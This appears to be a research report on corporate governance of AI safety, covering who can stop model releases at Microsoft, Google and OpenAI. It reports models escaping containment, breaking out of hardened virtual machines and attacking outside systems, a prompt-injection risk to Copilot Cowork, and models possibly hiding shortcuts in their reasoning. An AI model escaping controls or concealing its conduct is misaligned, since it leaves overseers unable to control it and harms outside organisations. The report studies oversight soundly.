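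Apart from the drilling itself, the company has another motive for doing this, as giving in too readily may invite further demands. *Taking Aim* (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017) argues that activists target the most receptive and the most resistant companies more than those in between.

This can happen even if the CSO wants the company to change. She can often promise a report on her own authority, but a promise to close a plant would need the agreement of people who may lose by it, so the concessions she can deliver quickly will mostly cost the company little. This is consistent with research that sorted climate proposals by type, in which requests for disclosure were more likely to end in negotiation and withdrawal than requests for changes in operations.

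Activists asked for less over the 2010s. *Greenwashing or Pragmatism?* (Liu, Pi and Wang, 2026) used an AI model to classify 1,932 environmental and social proposals that shareholders of S&P 500 companies voted on between 2010 and 2020. It separated "big asks", which demanded a change in policy, strategy or operations, such as selling off a business, from "small asks", which demanded disclosure, an audit or better oversight. The share of big asks fell from 34.6 per cent in 2010 to 3.8 per cent in 2020. Over the same period, average support for small asks rose from 20 to 29 per cent of votes, while support for big asks rose only from 13.4 to 17.3 per cent.

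Liu and colleagues argue that this was pragmatic. Activists have limited money for research, lawyers and campaigning, so they moved it to the proposals that shareholders were increasingly willing to support. In their model, activists submitted up to 10 per cent too many big asks in the first half of the decade, but the excess had almost disappeared by 2020.

But the model counts a proposal as worth submitting if it is likely to win a certain share of the vote, such as 25 per cent. It can therefore show that activists became better at winning votes, but not that small demands changed companies more than big ones would have. The data also exclude proposals that activists withdrew, so they don't show whether the demands they settled became smaller too.

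This trend can't easily explain the results of McDonnell and colleagues. Their data end in 2009, and a general fall in ambition would have affected the matched companies as well. The results could be explained if activists asked less specifically of companies that had a committee. The researchers themselves suggest that activists who form closer ties with a committee may become less radical and moderate their claims. In that case, a company would settle more often without having become more willing to change.

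Concessions that cost a company little can still lead to costlier ones. After the New York state pension fund submitted a proposal in 2020, the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs agreed to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 25 per cent by 2025, and it reached the target early. The fund submitted another proposal in 2023, and the company set further goals, including "near net-zero" emissions by 2050. King expects small reforms to grow in this way. The first target was a real change, but the 2050 goal costs little today, and most of the executives who set it will have retired before anyone can tell whether the company met it.

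### Whether companies keep their promises

*From Commitment to Implementation* (Berridge and Gerson, 2024), the source of the Cleveland-Cliffs case, examines what happened after companies settled. Berridge and Gerson work for Ceres, which promotes investor action on climate change. In 2021 Ceres tracked 151 climate proposals, and investors withdrew 70 of them in return for a commitment. Three years later there was enough information to assess 66 of these commitments. Companies had fully or mostly carried out 73 per cent of them, partially carried out 23 per cent, and failed to meet two.

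This record is better than the deflection account would suggest, although Ceres has an interest in showing that engagement works, and investors judged the quality. The figures also don't show how much the commitments cost. A company could easily score well if it had promised only to publish a report.

One of the two failures involved a costly commitment. Bank of America had said in published documents that it would stop financing fossil fuel development in the Arctic. It later withdrew the documents and replaced its restrictions with "enhanced due diligence", which allows it to finance such projects after a closer review. The other failure involved a cheap commitment. Darden Restaurants did not produce a report on its efforts to remove deforestation from its supply chain, though its talks with the investor were continuing.

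The 18 climate proposals that won a majority of votes in 2021 provide clearer evidence about cost. Such votes are not binding, but boards usually respect them. Companies carried out 11 of the 18 fully or mostly, six partially and one not at all. At least five of the other seven concerned emissions from a company's suppliers or from customers' use of its products. These emissions are hard for a company to reduce without changing what it buys or sells. An oil producer, for example, would have to sell less oil. Companies therefore seem to carry out most of what they agree to, but less of it when it affects their main business.

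Berridge and Gerson did not compare companies with and without a CSO, so their figures don't show whether having one makes a company more likely to keep its word.

### Data that would separate the two accounts

To find out whether a CSO gives activists real influence or helps the company manage them, researchers would have to record what activists first asked for and what they accepted, and estimate how much each concession cost the company. If CSOs give activists influence, companies that appoint one should grant more of the expensive demands. If CSOs mainly deflect activists, those companies should grant more requests for reports and meetings but no more requests to close a plant or drop a supplier, and activists should settle for less than they did before.

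Researchers would then have to check whether the company kept its promise and was still keeping it several years later. Bank of America would have looked like a success shortly after its announcement. Researchers should also check whether the harm decreased, to catch means–ends decoupling, in which a company carries out a policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose.

A fairly easy partial test would be to check which of the companies behind Ceres's 66 commitments had a CSO in 2021, and whether those with one kept more of their promises. The result would be only suggestive, because companies partially kept 15 of the commitments and broke two, which leaves few failures to compare.

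The recent fall in the number of CSOs allows a better test. McDonnell and colleagues could not see what happens when a company drops a committee or a report, because no company in their sample did so. Researchers could now compare companies that leave the CSO post empty with similar companies that fill it, and see which concede more to activists afterwards.

Studies of this question would have to allow for changes in the political climate, which affect both responsibility structures and concessions. The number of American CSOs more than doubled between 2021 and January 2025, yet the number of shareholder proposals withdrawn by their sponsors before a vote fell to a ten-year low in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Shareholder proposal withdrawals drop to 10-year low (2024)* (2024). More CSOs were evidently not enough to keep settlements from falling. But opponents of environmental and social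 policies also submit proposals, and a company with a committed CSO may have good reason to refuse those.

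## Who can stop a release at Microsoft and Google?

Under Microsoft's published rules, top executives make the final decision on its most capable models. Google's rules assign this decision to a "governance function" without identifying the people in it. Responsible AI staff at both companies test and review products and probably change many of them before release. But neither company's account of its process includes the number of releases stopped.

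Both companies have far more to review than a company that sells only a few AI models. Microsoft puts AI into office software, search, health advice and custom systems for individual customers, often using models that other companies trained. Google builds many products on Gemini, a family of models from its Google DeepMind laboratory. Someone who can stop a model on which many products depend therefore has much more power than someone who can stop only one feature.

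### Who sits above Microsoft's responsible AI officer

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, heads the Office of Responsible AI, which runs the reviews of the company's riskiest uses of AI. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a Responsible AI Council meets quarterly to oversee the whole programme. Brad Smith, vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, chief technology officer, lead the council. Its members are corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, including engineering and sales. Leaders in each division put the rules into practice, and "champions" in the product groups help with the daily work.

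The council meets four times a year, so it can set policy but can't rule on a product due to launch before its next meeting. Other people must make most of the decisions, perhaps Crampton's staff, division leaders, or Smith and Scott between meetings, but it isn't clear from Microsoft's description of the structure who does.

Scott and many of the vice presidents have jobs that give them an interest in releasing AI products. Smith, who is responsible for legal and public affairs, has a less direct interest. An objection from Crampton might well stand if the two men disagreed about a launch, but nothing in the published structure would allow her to stop them if they agreed to go ahead.

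Crampton may have another way to object, because Microsoft's responsible AI leaders also meet regularly with the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The bank studies linked active and knowledgeable board committees to smaller losses, so these meetings could be the most valuable part of the structure. Their value depends on how much time the committee spends on AI and whether Crampton can bring it an objection that Smith and Scott have rejected, neither of which Microsoft has explained.

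Crampton's reporting line is also unclear. Her office is part of the Trusted Technology Group. Teresa Hutson, who headed the group in 2025, signed that year's transparency report with Crampton. Crampton signed the foreword to the 2026 report alone, and its description of who oversees responsible AI doesn't mention the group or its head.

The same description doesn't give her office's budget or staff size. In 2024 Microsoft counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI, but they were spread across the company, and most presumably reported to the managers of the products they were checking.

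### How a product reaches a reviewer

The Responsible AI Standard is Microsoft's set of internal requirements for AI. The first version dates from 2019, and the company rewrote the standard over the past year. The new version has one chapter for teams that develop AI and another for teams that deploy AI applications from other companies. It separates core requirements, which apply to every model, platform or application, from scenario requirements, which apply only in certain cases. A team building an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) to book business travel would have to meet the core requirements for applications and extra ones for agents.

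One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, applies to chatbots that remember their users and hold long, open-ended conversations. Teams must use techniques that prevent the chatbot from behaving like a person and add stronger safeguards for young users. A chatbot that seems human may well keep people talking longer, so the first rule could reduce use of the product. If teams follow it, that rule is a better sign of influence than one that also improves the product.

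More than 80 employees from over 30 teams, including people who develop products, helped rewrite the Standard. Teams will probably find it easier to follow rules that people like them helped write. The product developers also had a chance to soften requirements that would have delayed them.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft product teams submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release, about ten every working day. Because that is too many to examine closely, employees answer a few factual questions about their product, and software then assigns the requirements that apply to it. Microsoft has added quality checks to this process. They matter a great deal because if a team wrongly describes its product as harmless, the product may never reach an expert who would catch the mistake.

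Central staff also do some testing. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. That is far fewer than the 2,500 submissions, so for most products the evidence must come from the product team or automated tests.

Still, this is a change from the interview studies, in which a team could avoid the responsible AI staff. A written rule at Microsoft now requires teams to submit their products.

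### Reviews of sensitive uses

Microsoft takes a closer look, called a Sensitive Use review, at products whose foreseeable use or misuse might have any of three effects. The system might have serious consequences for a person's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets health care first. It might cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a faulty safety alarm in a factory could. Or it might restrict human rights, for example through cameras that discourage people from assembling in public.

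Microsoft has received more than 1,900 of these cases since 2019. Over 450 came in the year to June 2026, nearly double the earlier average of about 240 a year. More than 30 per cent of the latest cases involved agents and similar systems. Nearly 30 per cent involved custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were for health care and life sciences.

It isn't clear who at Microsoft makes the final decision on a release. Microsoft says the Office of Responsible AI works with product teams "to provide guidance", which sounds like advice. A shorter version of the report describes a central process to verify, before release, that a team has dealt with the risks properly, which sounds more like a required approval. Both descriptions would fit if most teams need the reviewers' agreement in practice but a team with strong backing can appeal to someone more senior, though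 this is a guess. Microsoft has not published an appeal procedure or named the person who would decide an appeal.

The figures for the year also show how many cases came in, what kind they were and which industries they concerned, but not how many products the reviewers approved unchanged, altered or refused. Smith said in 2019 that the company had turned down a California police agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, but he didn't say how often it refused business like this.

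Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and arranges meetings inside Microsoft's office software, went through Sensitive Use review. The reviewers and the AI Red Team identified several risks, including that someone could take control of the agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document. The product team then made Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. Cowork also refuses requests to evaluate an individual employee's performance. Microsoft offered it to early users in March 2026 and to everyone in June.

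Some employers would presumably have liked the product to rate employees. If the reviewers insisted on the refusal to do so against the product team's wishes, they had real authority. But the team might have decided on it unprompted, and Microsoft credits the team with the safeguards and doesn't describe any disagreement.

Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using a person's own health records, had a similar history. The Office of Responsible AI and the product team worried that it would rely on poor sources or answer without enough information. A user with calf pain, for example, might not mention a recent long flight, which could point to a blood clot. The team therefore designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. In May 2026 Microsoft released it to a limited group of American adults.

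In both cases the product came out in stages and with more safeguards, as one would expect when a reviewer has some bargaining power. Neither case shows what happens when the reviewer opposes any release. Microsoft chose the examples, so the lack of a refusal among them is weak evidence that refusals don't happen.

### Models that Microsoft trains itself

Microsoft long relied on OpenAI for its most capable models but now trains some of its own. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers models that people could misuse to threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the framework with those of eleven other companies.

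Under the framework Microsoft published in February 2025, staff test a model's dangerous capabilities before and after adding safeguards, then recommend in writing whether to deploy the model. The executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. If Microsoft finds a risk that it can't reduce enough, it is supposed to pause development and deployment.

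In early 2026 Microsoft updated the framework to say more about models that manipulate people or escape human control. Microsoft says the changes did not alter how it operates, so the executives presumably still decide. They probably include Smith and Scott, who lead the council. Crampton's office can influence the recommendation, which matters if the executives know little about the model. But the framework doesn't give her a veto, and whoever trained the model can argue the opposite to the same executives.

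Microsoft first gave MAI-Thinking-1, a new general-purpose reasoning model, to selected customers and then released it as a public preview in August 2026. Its developers identified harmful content, misuse for cyberattacks and the risks of agents as the main things to test. The report on the model describes both release stages but not who approved the move from one to the next.

More detail is available on MAI-Image-1, which generates pictures from written descriptions. In a child safety review, its team noticed that the model could add children to a scene when the user had not asked for them, for example in a picture of people on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would also block some harmless pictures. This made the product slightly worse for ordinary users, so it is good evidence that safety concerns can prevail at Microsoft. But the stakes were small,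 because blocking a few harmless pictures is a much smaller concession than delaying a model.

The team that builds these models has since set up its own system for safety tests, in addition to the central ones, so it can find faults sooner. But if the central staff come to depend on the team's tests, they will mainly see the faults that the team thought to look for.

### The Bing test in India

The best-known failure of a safety review at Microsoft involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with OpenAI that was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed the build contained an early version of the then-unreleased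 GPT-4.

A Microsoft spokesman denied this at first, saying the tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The company later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

The board had formal authority to stop the test but couldn't in practice, because nobody asked it. Somebody may have ignored the rule, or the Bing team may not have thought of a small test as a release, even though the users in India were members of the public. Software companies constantly try out changes on a few users, and an engineer used to such tests might not notice that this one involved a new kind of model.

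When Microsoft issued its first denial, about a year and a half after the test, it either didn't know which model its own search engine had used or didn't check carefully before answering a reporter. A reviewer can't object to a test when the company has no reliable record of it. Microsoft now keeps inventories of its models and AI services, and the new Standard first requires every team to "know" its technology, including what it is for and how it could be used.

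One incident from 2022 is weak evidence about Microsoft in 2026. The company's rules are now much more detailed, and it now treats limited previews as a stage of release. But the new rules, like the old ones, depend on the product team first notifying someone.

### Who is responsible at Google

Google divides the work between the parent company and Google DeepMind. Laurie Richardson, vice president for trust and safety, signed the 2026 responsibility report for the company as a whole (Google, 2026). Her title covers much more than the release of new models, and no executive at Google has a role as clearly defined as Crampton's.

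Google DeepMind has relied on councils, which it described in April 2025. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Those principles had included a pledge not to build weapons until Google removed it in February 2025. Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led its responsibility work, chaired this council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory and its chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, which studies the extreme risks that could come from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

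Google DeepMind wrote at the time that the AGI Safety Council made recommendations and that the other council advised research and product teams. But the February 2025 version of its safety framework gave them a stronger role. When a model neared a dangerous level of capability, "appropriate" governance bodies had to approve the response plan, and the framework listed both councils and a third, Google-wide council as examples.

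The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), mentions none of the three councils. It requires approval from "the appropriate governance function" and describes the company's governance in a single paragraph, which lists clearly allocated responsibilities, reviews by legal, compliance and safety staff, and procedures for escalation. The councils may still do what they did in 2025. But because the framework doesn't name them, Google can change who decides without changing the framework, and outsiders can't tell whether the people who approve a model also benefit from its release.

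An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the update an overall improvement but called the governance section "thin". It also objected that the framework relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability. That objection is fair, but it largely applies to Microsoft too.

### What happens when a Gemini model becomes dangerous

Google DeepMind published the framework, the newest version it lists, in April 2026. It centres on critical capability levels, the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. The framework sets levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. A model reaches the weapons level, for example, if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack to increase expected harm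 on a severe scale.

Suppose a new Gemini model does well in tests of whether it could help a small group make a biological weapon. It would first cross an alert threshold, which Google sets a little below the critical level to allow for rapid progress. Staff would then examine the model more closely and prepare a response. If it had reached the critical level, they would train it to refuse such requests, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, and test how easily an attacker could get around these defences. They would also write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google could release the model to outsiders only after the governance function accepted that argument.

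Google's governance function has the formal authority to stop a release. If a model could speed up AI research or evade human control, the function must also approve risky uses inside Google, such as letting the model automate research or build security systems. This power is useful because a model that escapes control could do harm before it is released to customers.

The governance function has less say over whether development continues. When a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind needs adequate security to keep developing it, but not an approved safety case. By the time someone has to approve or refuse the release, the company may already have spent a great deal on training, and a refusal would waste much of that money.

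The standard for approval is also open to argument, because the people who decide may consider what other companies' models can do. If a rival has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, Google's release adds less risk, so the governance function may accept it more readily. This is logical for one company making one decision, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful could lower the standard for all of them. The same reasoning also gives product staff a strong argument against a safety executive who wants to wait.

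The framework makes a similar exception for security. It recommends a level of protection for each dangerous capability, but Google may decide that a lower level is enough, for instance if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it aims to balance safety with innovation. Because the rules are so flexible, the result depends heavily on who applies them.

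Google's framework covers the kind of test that Microsoft ran in India. A team can skip the full assessment of dangerous capabilities for a small release to trusted testers, but only if the governance function accepts the risk. The team still needs permission, but could get it with less evidence.

### The release of Gemini 4 Argon

Gemini 4 Argon is the first big release under Google's current framework for which the company has published a long safety report. Google announced the model on 30 September 2026. At first, only a small group of testers could use it, mainly to defend computer systems (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). On 13 October, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*).

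Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It assesses the model against the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and includes independent outside tests in each area. It also covers loss of control. One heading states that AI is not yet significantly accelerating AI research from end to end, and another that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

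This is much more evidence about a single model than Microsoft's transparency report gives for MAI-Thinking-1. But the main headings cover the model's abilities and safeguards, and none in the first 90 pages mentions a decision to release it or a person or council that made one, so a reader can follow the tests and their conclusions without finding out who had to be convinced.

At Google, Koray Kavukcuoglu announced the release of Gemini 4 Argon, and Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa (2026) wrote the accompanying article on safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Any of them might have taken part in the decision to release the model, but their titles and bylines don't establish that they did.

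Whoever decides on a release also depends on figures that others select. For example, a council might learn that a new model mentions fewer shortcuts in its written reasoning than the previous model. The new model might be taking fewer shortcuts, or it might only be mentioning them less often. A council member who didn't know how the test worked might not think to ask which.

### A central office or a council of leaders

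Applied to Microsoft's description of its oversight and to Google DeepMind's current framework, the six checks give these answers.

| | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | The office reviews; executive officers decide on the most capable models | A "governance function" must approve models at a critical level |
| Override | No appeal procedure given | Escalation procedures exist, without details |
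| Budget and staff | Not given for the office | Not given |
| Access to information | Teams' answers, test results and red team findings | Capability tests and, at a critical level, a safety case |
| Reporting line | Leaders have access to a board committee; Crampton's own line not given | Not given |
| Protection from removal | Not given for Crampton | Not given |

The two companies differ most in who reviews products. Microsoft's central office can compare products from across the company. If three customers in one year ask for software that decides which patients to treat first, its staff can notice the pattern and write a rule, whereas three separate sales teams would each see only one contract. The office has also handled more than 1,900 sensitive cases, so a product manager can't easily dismiss its objections as unprecedented.

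But the office learns about many products late and secondhand. To deal with this, Microsoft started a programme in 2025 in which the office examines new capabilities, such as AI agents that operate a computer, before formal rules exist for them. The office advises product teams while they can still change the design, which the people in the interview studies had wanted, but the advice is not binding.

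Senior researchers and managers, such as those who led Google DeepMind's councils in 2025, are better placed to spot problems early. They know which models are in training and can question the people who ran a test. They also have the standing to be heard. If a laboratory's co-founder thinks a model is too dangerous, the chief executive can't dismiss the concern as ignorance of the technology.

Ibrahim and Legg are a weaker check because they help to run the organisation seeking the release. They did not head the Gemini product, so they were not approving their own launch. But they shared in the laboratory's success, and a council of colleagues may find it awkward to block one another's projects. Google's framework has no rule to stop the people who approve its models from reviewing their own decisions, as European data protection law does for data protection officers.

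The two kinds of reviewer also differ in how much a refusal would hurt the company. If Crampton's office turns down a custom system for one hospital, Microsoft loses one contract. If Google's governance function holds back a new Gemini model, it may delay products across the company while competitors release theirs. The reasoning in Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that top executives would accept refusals that do little damage to the business and overrule those that do a lot. Crampton's office could therefore win most of its arguments over custom systems and still have little influence over the main Copilot products. A single count of refusals wouldn't show this, so Microsoft would have to report them separately for custom systems and for its own large products.

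Microsoft could do that fairly easily, because it already sorts its sensitive cases by type and industry and presumably records how each one ended. Google would first have to identify its governance function. It could then report, for each model that reached a critical level, whether that body accepted the first safety case or sent it back.

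## How much power do OpenAI's preparedness and safety heads have?

Under OpenAI's published rules, neither the head of preparedness nor the leader of its safety organisation can block a model's release. They test models and recommend safeguards, and then the chief executive, or someone he chooses, decides. A board committee can overrule him. Since September 2026, OpenAI has also been introducing a power for its safety lead to veto training runs, during which its models have recently caused serious trouble.

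### Who decides on a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's safety rules for releasing models. It covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The three abilities OpenAI tracks are helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level also needs them during development.

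Suppose a new model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon, which would put it at the High level. Staff test the model and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which consists of OpenAI leaders from several departments. If the SAG concludes that the model has reached the High level, it reviews a second report on the planned safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. It can then ask for more evidence or recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards.

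The recommendation goes to the chief executive or his delegate, who can reject it. Under Appendix B of the framework, the chief executive also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. He controls the resources for carrying out the framework and can decide without the SAG, which has no ability to "filibuster".

OpenAI's chief executive can go ahead without the SAG on dangerous models as well as harmless ones. OpenAI has some reason to allow this, because members who disagreed or were slow to read a report could otherwise delay a harmless product for weeks, but it already has a separate fast-track procedure for emergencies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, has called on OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the SAG. That would give the SAG a veto, but the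 chief executive could still decline to reappoint anyone who used it, so the veto would be safer if the board chose the members.

The SAG does have the final say on a few matters. It decides whether the framework covers a model in unclear cases, so a product team can't avoid review by calling a big change a small update. It also approves the company's descriptions of how each ability could lead to severe harm. The SAG decides whether to make a safety incident public when staff disagree, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's current safeguards. These powers affect what the company examines and discloses more than what it releases.

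Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, with some limits on sensitive information. This makes it more awkward for the chief executive to reject a recommendation, because his staff could find out. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases but not the SAG's advice, so outsiders can't count how often the chief executive has rejected it.

Even that count would be hard to interpret because, under the framework, the SAG is supposed to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. If the SAG follows this instruction, it will seldom recommend against a release altogether. It will more often ask for a stricter filter or a smaller group of first users, and the chief executive will have little reason to refuse.

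OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google's framework allows similar reasoning, but OpenAI's requires the company to announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The announcement matters most because it would give campaigners and the board something specific to object to.

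### The committee that can overrule the chief executive

The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the chief executive's decisions and demand reports from him, and the board can reverse those decisions. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on its first version in 2024 but left later that year, when the company made it independent of management.

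The SSC's strongest power comes from outside the framework. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure after it committed, among other things, to let the committee require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business, and under the agreement Kolter does not sit on the business's board.

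The committee's power is the closest thing OpenAI has to a strong veto. The chief executive can't override the committee, and he would have trouble abolishing its power because OpenAI promised two state attorneys general that the committee would have it. The directors have less to gain from any particular launch than he does, although the Foundation owns a large stake in the business.

The public does not know how often the committee has used this power. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee may never have needed to intervene, if the chief executive changes his plans when he expects the directors to object.

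The bank studies suggest that such a committee works best when it meets often and has expert members. Kolter has the expertise, but directors are not present when staff test a model, and most of their information comes from a management team that wants to release the model. The committee would work better if SAG members could bring it their objections directly, particularly ones that the chief executive had already rejected.

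### The head of preparedness

Appendix B doesn't mention the head of preparedness. It makes the SAG responsible for overseeing the framework in partnership with "the safety organization leader", who runs a larger department. Anthropic's framework, by contrast, gives duties to its Responsible Scaling Officer.

The preparedness team was more prominent in the first version of the framework, from December 2023. OpenAI asked the team to run safety drills and to collect proposed safeguards from other departments for the team's reports. It also created the SAG to help the company's leaders and board make decisions. In the 2025 version, OpenAI shifted priority from drills to continual testing and described the SAG's role in more detail.

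Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first head of preparedness. OpenAI moved him to other research in 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him but left the post in 2025 for other work at the company. OpenAI advertised the vacancy in December 2025, and in February 2026 it appointed Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked at Anthropic.

Neither of the first two preparedness heads stayed two years, which is short even compared with CSOs, who seem to last three or four on average. Both moved to other jobs inside OpenAI, so there is no sign that the company punished them for objecting. But frequent turnover makes it harder for whoever holds the job to build the trust and contacts an adviser needs.

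The vacancy is better evidence about the post's authority. OpenAI kept releasing models in 2025, including GPT-5 in August, while it had no head of preparedness. If a release had needed that person's signature, the company would have had to fill the post or appoint a deputy first. The SAG and the chief executive could evidently handle releases without one.

The holder may still have considerable influence. The job advertisement, summarised by SiliconANGLE (2025), put the post in the Safety Systems department. Its duties included developing accounts of how models could cause harm, running tests, setting risk thresholds, and determining when a model needs more safeguards or restrictions. Under Appendix B, this last duty can only mean proposing such measures. But the SAG has to rely on somebody's tests, and whoever designs them helps decide which dangers it hears about. In Aghion and Tirole's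 model, a subordinate gets real authority this way, by knowing more than the people who decide.

That influence depends on having a team to run the tests, which is why the events of July 2026 matter.

### Was the preparedness team disbanded?

In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety work. Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems, left, and Mia Glaese and Saachi Jain took on larger roles. The company also moved some safety staff into research.

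The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article for the technology site The Next Web. Both accounts could be partly right, because a team can keep its name and its head while most of its former staff report to research managers. It would help to know who sets those people's priorities, who decides their pay, and whether Scandinaro can still order a test that the research department doesn't want.

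There is a good argument for moving safety staff into research. The dangers OpenAI has faced this year arose during training and testing, long before a product team would have asked for a review. Safety staff who work alongside the people training a model know what it is currently doing and can build monitoring into the research systems, which a separate department would have to ask for.

The argument for making safety staff independent of the research department is that research leaders are under pressure to train and release models quickly. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models attacked other organisations. Executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed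 to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. If safety staff belong to the research department, the manager who hears such a warning may also have to meet the release deadline.

OpenAI could reduce this risk by letting a safety executive set the pay of safety staff who work in research, but it isn't clear that the July reorganisation did this. When OpenAI tightened its rules in August, Glaese and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained the changes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). That suggests safety and research leaders were working closely together, but it doesn't show who would prevail if they disagreed.

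### The pause in August

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in the late summer and autumn of 2026. Both pauses followed incidents in which its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and reached outside systems.

Another cause of the August pause was OpenAI's conclusion on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and gave no start date. Many other tasks involving Astra also had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems.

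OpenAI wrote that the changes had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no total, but said that monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what it takes to run the monitored models. A company that needed 1,000 chips to run a model during training would need about another 200 to monitor it. AI researchers compete for computing power more than for any other resource, so giving up this much is a far bigger sacrifice than paying a few more salaries in a safety department. The head of preparedness could not have approved it alone, because the chief executive controls the framework's resources.

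It is debatable whether the August measures met OpenAI's own rules. Under the framework, the company must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text gives detailed examples only for the High standard. OpenAI stopped some work on Astra and let other work continue under its strictest new safeguards. Whether this complied with the rule depends on whether a model that "may" be Critical triggers it and, if so, whether those safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's announcement doesn't identify who made these judgments.

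Still, the framework seems to have changed OpenAI's behavior. Once staff concluded that Astra might be Critical, the company extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools, not just training and tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and set out stronger safeguards for release. A test result led to more expensive precautions, which is how a safety framework should work. OpenAI has since released the model.

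### The pause in September

OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*, the company also stopped running them with tools. It planned a new training run rather than resume training the model involved in the incident, so it gave up at least some of the work it had already paid for.

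OpenAI made a restart depend on checking its repairs and on further tests by simulated attackers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company's strongest models tried to break through the new barriers and found ways out of hardened virtual machines, which are meant to seal off one computer program from the rest. Tests like these help safety staff, who can show how an escape happened instead of having to persuade anyone that one is possible.

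It is not publicly known who ordered either pause. Under Appendix B, the chief executive or his delegate makes the final decisions, so he probably ordered or at least approved both. He may have followed advice from the SAG, Glaese or Scandinaro, or he may have decided first and consulted them afterwards.

The pauses therefore show that OpenAI will delay valuable work for safety, but not that a safety executive can make it do so. The company also had other reasons to stop, since the summer incident had led to a Senate investigation and another escape during training would have been embarrassing as well as dangerous. A pause that a safety executive ordered before anything had gone wrong, against the research department's wishes, would be a better test of her authority.

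### The right to stop a run

In August OpenAI gave its on-call staff a duty that comes closer to real power. If the monitoring system detects an apparent breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

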